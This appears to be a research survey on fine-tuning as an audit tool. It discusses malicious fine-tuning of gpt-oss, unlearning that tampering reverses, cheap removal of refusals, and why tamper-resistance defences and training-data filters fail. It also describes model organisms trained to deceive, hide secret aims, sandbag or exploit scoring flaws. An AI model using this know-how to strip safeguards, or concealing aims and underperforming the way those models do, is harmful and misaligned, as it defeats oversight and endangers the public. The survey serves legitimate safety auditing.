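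The speed is good evidence that the models had kept the knowledge. The single step used 64 excerpts of at most 512 tokens each, or no more than 32,768 tokens in total, from biology papers that the researchers classed as non-hazardous. A model could hardly learn so much about a different, hazardous part of biology from so little text. Other researchers have broken leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated examples, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI.

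Che and colleagues did not tune a control model that had never learned the subject. The original model is a poor substitute because it already knew the material and had little to gain; tampering raised its score by only one point. Better evidence comes from models whose developers filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data. Tse and colleagues report from several studies that these models resist adversarial fine-tuning far more strongly than models that developers patch after training. If models were learning the material from the tuning data, those with filtered pretraining should have caught up just as fast.

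Fine-tuning doesn't always undo this kind of training so easily. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, made Le and colleagues' password-locked models resist fine-tuning, although their abilities were intact. Failing to restore an ability therefore doesn't prove that unlearning has removed it.

### Can tuning predict prompt attacks that nobody has tried?

For closed models, the practical question is whether auditors can learn anything about future jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) from fine-tuning results. Che and colleagues tested this by using their prompt-based attacks as stand-ins for jailbreaks not yet invented. They compared the better result from two kinds of fine-tuning with the best prompt attack on each model, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

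The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack and withheld the details from the researchers who had built the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. A tester who relied on fine-tuning to estimate the worst misuse would have underestimated it for the other five.

The 65 results are also not fully independent. All the models descend from Llama 3 8B, and most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs. Two checkpoints from one run will often respond to an attack in the same way, so the study is closer to eight or nine separate tests than to 65.

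Even when fine-tuning gives a valid upper bound on what prompt attacks can achieve, that bound can be far too high. For representation rerouting, it was 38 points above the best prompt attack. For the original model, the error went the other way, with prompts raising its score to 75% and tampering only to 71%. Fine-tuning is most useful as a warning about prompt attacks when the developer has suppressed something that it can restore, and nothing had been suppressed in the original model.

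Milder forms of tampering, such as pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, better predicted which models were relatively vulnerable. Their results correlated with the success of prompt attacks, including the Institute's. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the success of the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. When those four could include tampering, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is modest, so tampering adds information but doesn't replace a wide range of prompts.

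The predictions did not generalize well to other tasks. Success in restoring knowledge on WMDP-Bio was a poor predictor of how the same models would do on a separate biology test from the Institute. An auditor interested in a particular danger therefore has to test for it directly.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning to simulate an attacker before it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a determined attacker would change the model first. They trained gpt-oss to develop dangerous abilities and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

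They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good reinforcement learning software, the means to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few criminals fit this description, but they may not need to, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, as Tse and colleagues point out.

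Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, without much loss in its score on a difficult science test. They then trained copies further for biology and for hacking, and also tested a copy that had received only the anti-refusal training. Comparing that copy with the released model helps show how much ability the released model's refusals had hidden, and comparing it with the biology and hacking copies helps show how much the later training added.

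For biology, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on specialist questions and let it browse the web. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
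| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | About equal |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The biggest change was on the long-answer questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned copy beat the experts. Much of that gain must come from ability the model already had. Across all the tests, Wallace and colleagues credit the improvement partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater ability in biology.

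SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the tuned copy did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. In the test of unwritten practical knowledge, Wallace and colleagues also chose each answer by a vote among several copies, but this did not improve results further.

They also checked whether filtering the pretraining data had made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had apparently made little difference. Filtering in other studies removed much more data and worked much better. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend on the details of the filter.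 Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists this as a question that outside researchers can measure directly with fine-tuning access.

### Why hacking ability barely improved

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 puzzles in which the model must break into a program or system to find hidden text. The tuned copy did slightly better than the original on a separate set of professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. It scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without help.

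The methods that had worked for biology helped little with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The tuned copy didn't try to browse the web in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so training on a few hundred more puzzles added little.

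Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps. Neither added more than four points. They then estimated how far simple persistence would get an attacker, using this formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Suppose *p* is 10%. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and twelve attempts give a 72% chance of success. If α is 0.5, twelve attempts are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance falls to 31%. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts,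 but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably couldn't.

These results come from a 2025 model. A newer model that manages its time and tools well could score much higher before any fine-tuning, and might also improve more with it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, a report Thinking Machines cites in arguing for caution about open weights.

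### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI asked whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss up to what it calls High capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach this level in either biology or hacking, even after tuning with OpenAI's best methods.

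This conclusion depends on how close the tuning came to the real worst case. Wallace and colleagues say an attacker might do better because their own training data were limited, their software for running the model was fairly simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. The test scores are also an indirect measure. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and a novice with a model that answers them well may still fail in a laboratory.

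Besides the absolute risk of what gpt-oss can do, OpenAI assessed its marginal risk, which is how much it would add to the danger from open-weight models that people could already download. Wallace and colleagues tuned only gpt-oss and gave it a browser, while most of the comparison models had neither advantage. The comparison therefore probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which is the safer error. Even so, they concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability of open-weight models but would not advance it significantly.

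The answer to this second question can change within weeks. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the tuned copy generally stronger. When Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the assessment, OpenAI added them and found them competitive with the tuned copy in biology. Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested on models that two other companies had just released.

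Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach as a moving target that depends on the company's internal rules. This is a fair objection to judging releases by marginal risk. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, ten releases that each add two points on a test will add twenty in total. One careless release also makes the next one look more acceptable. Wallace and colleagues raise the same problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. Transformer also complains that OpenAI acted without external oversight, but this is overstated because outside experts reviewed the method before the release.

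### What METR's review could check

One of those reviewers was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reviewed OpenAI's method using an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and test transcripts, but did not train or test gpt-oss itself. The transcripts came from a fine-tuned copy of o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. METR and the other reviewers could also question the researchers in a one-hour session.

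METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR reports that these conditions did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, used data OpenAI could obtain and took no more than 14 working days to carry out.

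METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One urgent request led OpenAI to fix an error in an early version of the test on published lab protocols. The error had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI tested all the models again. This test mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. METR also asked for training data more like that test, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors to the biology training. Without such data, a low score might have reflected poor preparation by the testers.

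METR writes that OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table lists 8: 5 of 7 on bringing out abilities, 2 of 6 on further tests, 0 of 1 on safeguards and 1 of 3 on other information. The model card counts 11 of 22 recommendations from all the outside reviewers, so it doesn't show which count is right. More importantly, METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the other only partly addressed.

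That last item was a request for clear criteria defining High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore judge whether the experiments were a reasonable way to measure dangerous ability, but not whether the results justified OpenAI's conclusion. Also, if nobody outside the company has seen a threshold, little stops the company from changing it after seeing the scores.

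A review like this is good at finding weak tests, missing data and unstated assumptions while the developer still has time to act. It requires far less access than an audit in which outsiders fine-tune the model, and it gives no one else a dangerous copy. But it can't replace such an audit. METR had to trust that OpenAI ran the final experiments well and reported them accurately, and it could not follow up its own suspicions by training the model differently.

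SecureBio's tests filled part of this gap by providing outside results on OpenAI's tuned copy. They could not show whether better training would have produced a more dangerous copy. Once OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could repeat the tuning, but a worrying result could no longer stop the release.

### Where worst-case testing stands in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's criteria for testing suited to open weights, and most met none.

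The clearest later use of the method was on Thinking Machines' Inkling models, the larger of which was released on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company trained copies of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested the copies on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that they gave no help with dangerous tasks beyond what other open-weight models already gave.

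As Thinking Machines describes it, this test was narrower than OpenAI's. The company removed refusals but does not report training the models to be better at biology or hacking. The results show what someone could do with Inkling after removing its safeguards, probably the most common kind of tampering. They are weaker evidence of what a well-funded team with specialist data could do. The company also gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the tuned copies came to a dangerous level.

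Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines does not mention giving any of the four the fine-tuned copies or letting them fine-tune the model themselves. It based its decision to release the model on marginal risk, because models at least as capable in these areas were already available.

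By November 2026 a Chinese developer had also endorsed worst-case testing. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the model developer Z.AI, call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing open weights and recommend giving auditors full access to the weights. They reason that the developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it rather than by how the released version behaves.

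They describe Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of caution. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. This shows that a developer can delay publishing weights for safety reasons. However, the description does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, so it does not show that Z.AI has adopted the test its staff recommend.

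Fine-tuning gives a lower bound on what an attacker could extract from a model. It shows that at least one training method reaches a certain level of danger, but a better method might go further. Tse and colleagues also claim that tampering tests provide upper bounds, which is too strong. Fine-tuning is still worth doing because its lower bound is higher and more realistic than the one from prompting.

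Developers have no standard procedure for using fine-tuning to estimate a model's worst misuse. Casper and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how sensitive the results are to training settings and whether to measure an attack by the number of training steps, the compute or the effort it takes. Most research has studied fine-tuning alone, although attackers can also merge, prune or compress models, and any of these can weaken safety training. Testing every combination would be impractical, and nobody yet knows which ones a tester can safely leave out.

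## What can fine-tuning show about a model's honesty and aims?

Fine-tuning can give an auditor useful leads about behaviour that a model conceals, but a tuned copy's statements about itself are weak evidence until the auditor has checked them against the original model. Honesty and aims concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. If training brings out an ability, the auditor has learned that the model can be trained to show it, even if the training also changed other things. But successful training on honest answers makes a model more honest, so the tuned copy's honesty is not evidence that the original was honest.

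An auditor might train a copy of a model to admit its mistakes, then ask the copy whether it has a hidden aim. A yes could mean that the original model had the aim and concealed it, or that the copy learned to say yes to such questions. A no could mean that there was never a hidden aim, or that the training erased it.

### Training a model to be honest

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a comparison of honesty and lie-detection methods on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers, the best single method was fine-tuning on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception. The training data was unrelated to the test topics. Fine-tuning raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when combined with certain prompts.

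Tuning helped less with detecting lies. When the researchers simply asked a model whether its own statement was true, it scored 0.82, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. An honesty-tuned model acting as the judge scored 0.88. In later work, published in August 2026, Anthropic found that tuned detectors barely beat prompted ones on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, got a much larger gain in an easier setting. They trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's tuning service on 770 short conversations. In each one, the assistant answered a school-level question, wrongly in half of the cases, and then stated truthfully whether its answer had been right.

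Li and colleagues next gave the tuned copy long tasks with a secret second aim, such as booking only one airline's flights although they cost far more. They instructed it in the prompt to keep this aim confidential. Untuned GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret aim, while the tuned copy almost always admitted it. In control runs without a secret aim, the copy falsely admitted to having one in 0–1% of cases. The F1 score, which is 1 only if a model admits every real aim and no imaginary ones, was 0 for untuned GPT-4.1 and 0.98 for the tuned copy. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task.

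The fine-tuned copy still carried out the secret aims about as often as before, so the training had changed its answers about the aims without removing the aims themselves. But these aims were written in the prompt, where the model could read them, and a model that acquires an aim in training has no such text.

Developers are also trying similar training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take shortcuts. Auditors should ask whether a model has already had such training, because it changes the baseline.

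### When training erases the behaviour

*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026), which shares two authors with *Spilling the Beans*, later tested that paper's method on a behaviour that came from training, with much worse results. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow instructions hidden in the prompt as encoded text, such as an instruction to reply in Polish, and to deny having done so. They tested the model on 176 prompts with a hidden instruction and 224 without.

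Before honesty training, the model followed 81% of the hidden instructions and confessed less than 1% of the time. Afterward, it confessed on 59% of the prompts with a hidden instruction but followed only 8% of the instructions. It confessed 103 times and followed an instruction 14 times, so at least 89 confessions came after answers in which it had not followed one. It also confessed on 28% of the prompts with no hidden instruction.

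Training on 500 ordinary chat examples also cut the rate of following hidden instructions from 82% to 8%, so the effect was not specific to honesty training. Some planted traits last longer. One model's false belief about an Olympic medal appeared in 77% of its answers before ordinary chat training and 29% afterwards.

This casts some doubt on Anthropic's 2025 result. That study included models of the same kind but, as Basani and colleagues note, did not report whether those models still followed hidden instructions after honesty training.

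The cause of a confession matters less when the model is concealing facts rather than an aim. In the comments on the post by Basani and colleagues, a researcher reported that ordinary chat training broke the censorship in most of the Chinese models they had studied about as well as honesty training did. An auditor can check what a model reveals about a historical event against other sources, but usually can't check a confessed aim this way.

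### Adapters that report hidden behaviour

Some newer methods train an adapter to make a model describe what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this in three steps:

1. They made several hundred copies of a model and trained each one to have a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. They trained a single adapter across these copies, so that each copy described its own behaviour when asked.
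3. They attached the adapter to new copies with behaviours it had not been trained to report.

The adapter was also trained to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. For 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, it produced a correct description at least once. An AI agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested.

The results were weaker for the two sandbagging models from the UK auditing game. With the adapter, they claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. If 5% of models sandbag, one such claim raises the probability that a model is sandbagging only from 5% to about 10%.

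Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model with 52 known behaviours that all served one aim, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The adapter brought out 16 of the behaviours, while the model alone reported two. It never stated the aim behind them.

The adapter also worked less well on behaviour that was already in the model before the researchers made their copies. Correct reports fell from 22–26% of responses to 8–10%. Most external auditors face this harder case, because they usually receive a finished model without its earlier versions.

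*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) instead trains a new adapter for each audited model. It measures how the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data differ from those on ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to reproduce that difference when the model describes itself. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains an "honest persona" that switches on after each answer and reviews it.

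| Adapter | Tested on | Correct reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | Eight Qwen models | 39% of questions | 59% of answers |
| Adapter for each model | The same eight models | 66% of questions | 29% of answers |
| Honest persona | One Llama model that exploits scoring flaws | 96.6% of bad answers | 4.7% of clean answers |

The first two rows overstate how useful the adapters would be in practice. Kutsyk and Zieliński counted a question as correct if any of five answers matched the hidden behaviour, but an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't tell which answer to believe. The introspection adapter was also unpredictable. It identified one French-language behaviour on every question but never identified a similar one, and in the second case at least 99% of its answers described behaviours the model did not have. The newer adapter was more consistent,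 but training it requires the model's fine-tuning data and activations.

Dietz and colleagues compared their persona with an ordinary Llama model, which caught 46.1% of the bad answers. The ordinary model had no persona training, so the gap doesn't show how much the persona gained from access to the audited model's own knowledge. The written reviews are better evidence, because some correctly named fictional scoring preferences, such as one for mentioning country populations, that the audited model had learned in training and an outsider could not have known.

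All these tests used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on unplanned side effects in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. The adapter had to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a category such as political persuasion. On models and categories that were not in its training data, it was right 56% of the time for Qwen models and 52% for Gemma models. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have been right 48% and 51% of the time, respectively.

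### What emergent misalignment shows

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Others have since reproduced the effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies from question to question, so an auditor who asks only a few may miss it.

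The effect can occur without a dataset of bad examples. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Once the model began cheating, it also misbehaved more in other tests, including tests for sabotage. This did not happen when the researchers penalised cheating. Adding a single line to the training prompts that presented cheating as acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. How far bad behaviour spreads therefore seems to depend on both the behaviour and how training presents it.

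Auditors can use this kind of training to measure how fragile a model's good behaviour is. They could train several models on the same flawed data and compare how many examples it takes before each one misbehaves on unrelated questions. This fragility matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or the developer plans to train it further.

Emergent misalignment doesn't show that the untuned model had a bad aim. Llama gave no misaligned answers before training, and the bad examples came from the researchers. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The original model therefore influences which answers become misaligned, but this could also be true of a model with no hidden aim.

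A matched control allows a stronger conclusion. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, models with a hidden behaviour and their controls were given the same training, and the behaviour became widespread sooner in the models that already had it. This method doesn't rely on a model's account of itself, but the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour before collecting examples of it.

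### Are tuned self-reports evidence or artefacts?

The best argument for self-reports is that very little training can produce correct ones. Shenoy and colleagues more than doubled the rate of correct reports from a Qwen model by training a single set of numbers that is added to the activations in one layer. Such a small addition could hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so much of the information must already have been in the tuned models.

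Kutsyk and Zieliński tested this another way, by training a reporting adapter for each of five checkpoints of a model that was learning to answer in French after a trigger word. At the first two checkpoints, when the model had learned little or none of the behaviour, the adapters were correct on at most 8% of questions. At the later three, when the trigger mostly worked, they were correct on more than 50%. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so an adapter that only paraphrased it should have done equally well from the start.

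However, many reports clearly reflect the training that produced them. When Basani and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model about hidden aims, it often repeated phrases from its training, such as "my last answer was not the truth". Kutsyk and Zieliński trained their adapters on answers that began by agreeing that the model did something unusual, which may encourage made-up reports. Independent raters also accepted only about 30% of the reports that an AI judge had classed as correctly describing a broad behaviour.

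*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on either true or false final answers, then tested them on unrelated subjects, including Chinese political censorship. Both kinds of training changed the models in the same way. If a model seems more honest after honesty training, the content of the training may therefore not be the reason.

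Self-reports can contain real information, but an auditor can't tell from a report alone whether it is invented. An auditor should treat each one as a lead and test it on the original model. If a tuned copy reports that it switches to French after a certain word, the auditor can send the original that word and see whether it switches. Vague claims about aims are much harder to check, and the evidence that adapters can report aims is also weaker.

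### The controls an auditor needs

Auditors need to test their method on models whose hidden behaviour is already known. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models using seven training techniques. How easily interpretability tools could find the hidden behaviour depended strongly on how they had trained it in, and more realistic training often made it harder to find. A method that works only when the hidden behaviour is easy to find may therefore fail on a real model.

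These test models should also remain generally capable after training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking this, but most of the studies it reviews reported only whether the model showed the intended behaviour. In a test of honesty, the model must also believe something different from what it says. As Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out, a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue.

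Many test models don't clearly meet this condition. The post accompanying *Did you lie?* reports a survey of seven families of models trained to deceive. For most families, the survey found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For the paper, Cooney, Africa and Irving therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed something different from what they said.

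The auditor should give models without the hidden trait the same training and questions, to measure how often the method produces false reports. Another copy of the suspect model should get ordinary chat training of the same length. If both copies of the suspect model change equally, the honesty examples probably weren't the cause. The auditor should also check that each copy still shows any behaviour seen in the original. That check would have exposed the problem that Basani and colleagues found.

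Auditors should repeat the training several times. On one test by Yoshida and colleagues, a standard adapter's accuracy averaged 44% over three runs, with a standard deviation of almost 11 points. Dietz and colleagues trained each version of their persona only once because of the cost, so their study can't show how much the high accuracy they reported would vary between runs.

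## How does fine-tuning remove safety training, and what safeguards does audit access need?

Fine-tuning can undo most of a model's refusals with a few examples, and even harmless training data can weaken them. An auditor who fine-tunes a model may therefore produce a copy that helps with almost any request, so the developer has to control who can use that copy. The auditor's test material also needs protection, because a developer that sees it could use it to train its next model.

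### How little training it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public tuning service, for less than $0.20. They sent the tuned copy 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% before training to 88.8% afterwards. For a small version of Meta's Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

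Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals less, but still substantially. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 31.8% of the harmful requests, up from 5.5%. For Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for schools could weaken the chatbot's refusals without noticing.

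Newer models have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals cut the rate to zero in a copy of the model, but training that copy on the same 100 examples raised it to 59.6%.

These figures probably overstate the danger of careful tuning. In the first experiment, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell from 69% to 55%, so the training had damaged the model's general performance. When Guo and colleagues trained an adapter on the same 100 examples, Llama gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time and kept its MMLU score. But with 5,000 examples, the rate rose to 44.8%. An auditor who trains a small adapter on harmless data may preserve most of the model's refusals, but should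 check that it still refuses.

### Why refusals are so fragile

The leading explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment". In this account, safety training makes the model likely to open with words such as "I'm sorry", and a refusal follows from that opening. It has much less effect on what the model would write after a different opening.

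The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the product of two others:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 0.8 probability of starting to comply with a harmful request and a 0.8 probability of completing the answer once it has started. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the product, 0.64. Safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but doesn't change the second, so the product falls to 0.0008. If fine-tuning then raises the first to 0.5, the product rises to 0.4, although the model has learned nothing new about the harmful subject. This may also be why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training, since nearly every harmless example opens by doing what the user asked.

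The paper reports that extending safety training beyond the first few tokens often made models more robust to common attacks. Limiting how far fine-tuning could change those first tokens also made refusals last longer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treated shallow alignment as an established property of current models.

Guo and colleagues found evidence for a similar explanation inside the model. In the tuned Llama, the middle layers still produced a signal to refuse, but a signal to comply overtook it near the output. Copying the original model's final-layer activations into the tuned copy restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing at the start of an answer. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model to recognise harmful requests in general, so it must have kept that ability.

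Starting every answer with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with the most safety training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in a copy with less. The opening words therefore have a large effect, but they are not the only factor.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that training on an unrelated task can end up changing the weights that control refusals. This contradicts a common view that such interference should be rare because a model has so many weights. According to the paper, the first updates may avoid the weights that matter for safety, but the shape of the loss gradually steers training towards them. Under its assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A safety check early in a run could therefore give false reassurance.

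### Do tamper-resistant models hold up?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safety training harder to remove, and most fail against a determined attacker. In *TamperBench*, first published in February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

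They also required the tampered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this condition, the search could pick models that comply with every request but are too damaged to give useful answers. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when they searched only for harm.

Even with the condition, every model's worst harm score was above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The ordinary version reached 0.88. The most resistant one, trained with a method called tamper attack resistance, reached 0.76, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. The same method had made a model useless for conversation in Che and colleagues' unlearning tests.

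Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves. Four changed the average harm score by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models tested. Two others cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score below 0.1, but the average harm score after tampering was still at least 0.70.

One result suggests that published defences often look better than this because they are tested against weak attacks. After the researchers adjusted a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack, it cut that attack's harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences they adjusted. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier survey which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

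Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave harm scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so larger size offers no obvious protection. The study covers only refusals. It did not include models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the pretraining data, and such models resist tampering better.

### Why filters get in an auditor's way

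A company that sells fine-tuning can filter its customers' training data. But an auditor testing how dangerous a model could become in biology may need the same data as an attacker. A filter based only on the data can't distinguish the auditor from the attacker, so a filter that catches more of an attacker's data will also block more of the auditor's.

Filters can also miss harmful training data. In 2023, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in one experiment. GPT-4 classified every one as harmful, so better filtering was already possible. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, which passed every filter they tried. Fine-tuning on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%. A strict filter may therefore block honest auditors more reliably than skilled attackers.

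A service can also mix safety examples into every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. This helps protect the public, but in an audit it could hide the ability the auditor is trying to measure.

Vetted auditors therefore need separate fine-tuning access without these filters and additions. They would need less harmful data if the developer let them start from a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists such a model among the things evaluators may need. Auditors would still need specialist data to find out how much more dangerous the model could become with training.

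### Safeguards in order of use

Unfiltered access creates three main risks, and no single safeguard covers all of them: someone could misuse the tuned copy, the auditor's findings could leak, or an outsider could steal the model's weights or trade secrets.

| Safeguard | Main risks it reduces |
|---|---|
| Vetting and contracts | Misuse, leaked findings, lost trade secrets |
| Review of training data | Misuse |
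| Isolated training | Stolen weights, misuse |
| Keeping tuned copies on the developer's servers | Stolen weights, misuse |
| Restricted outputs | Leaked findings, lost trade secrets |
| Logs | All three, mostly by exposing them afterwards |
| Testing after training | Misuse |
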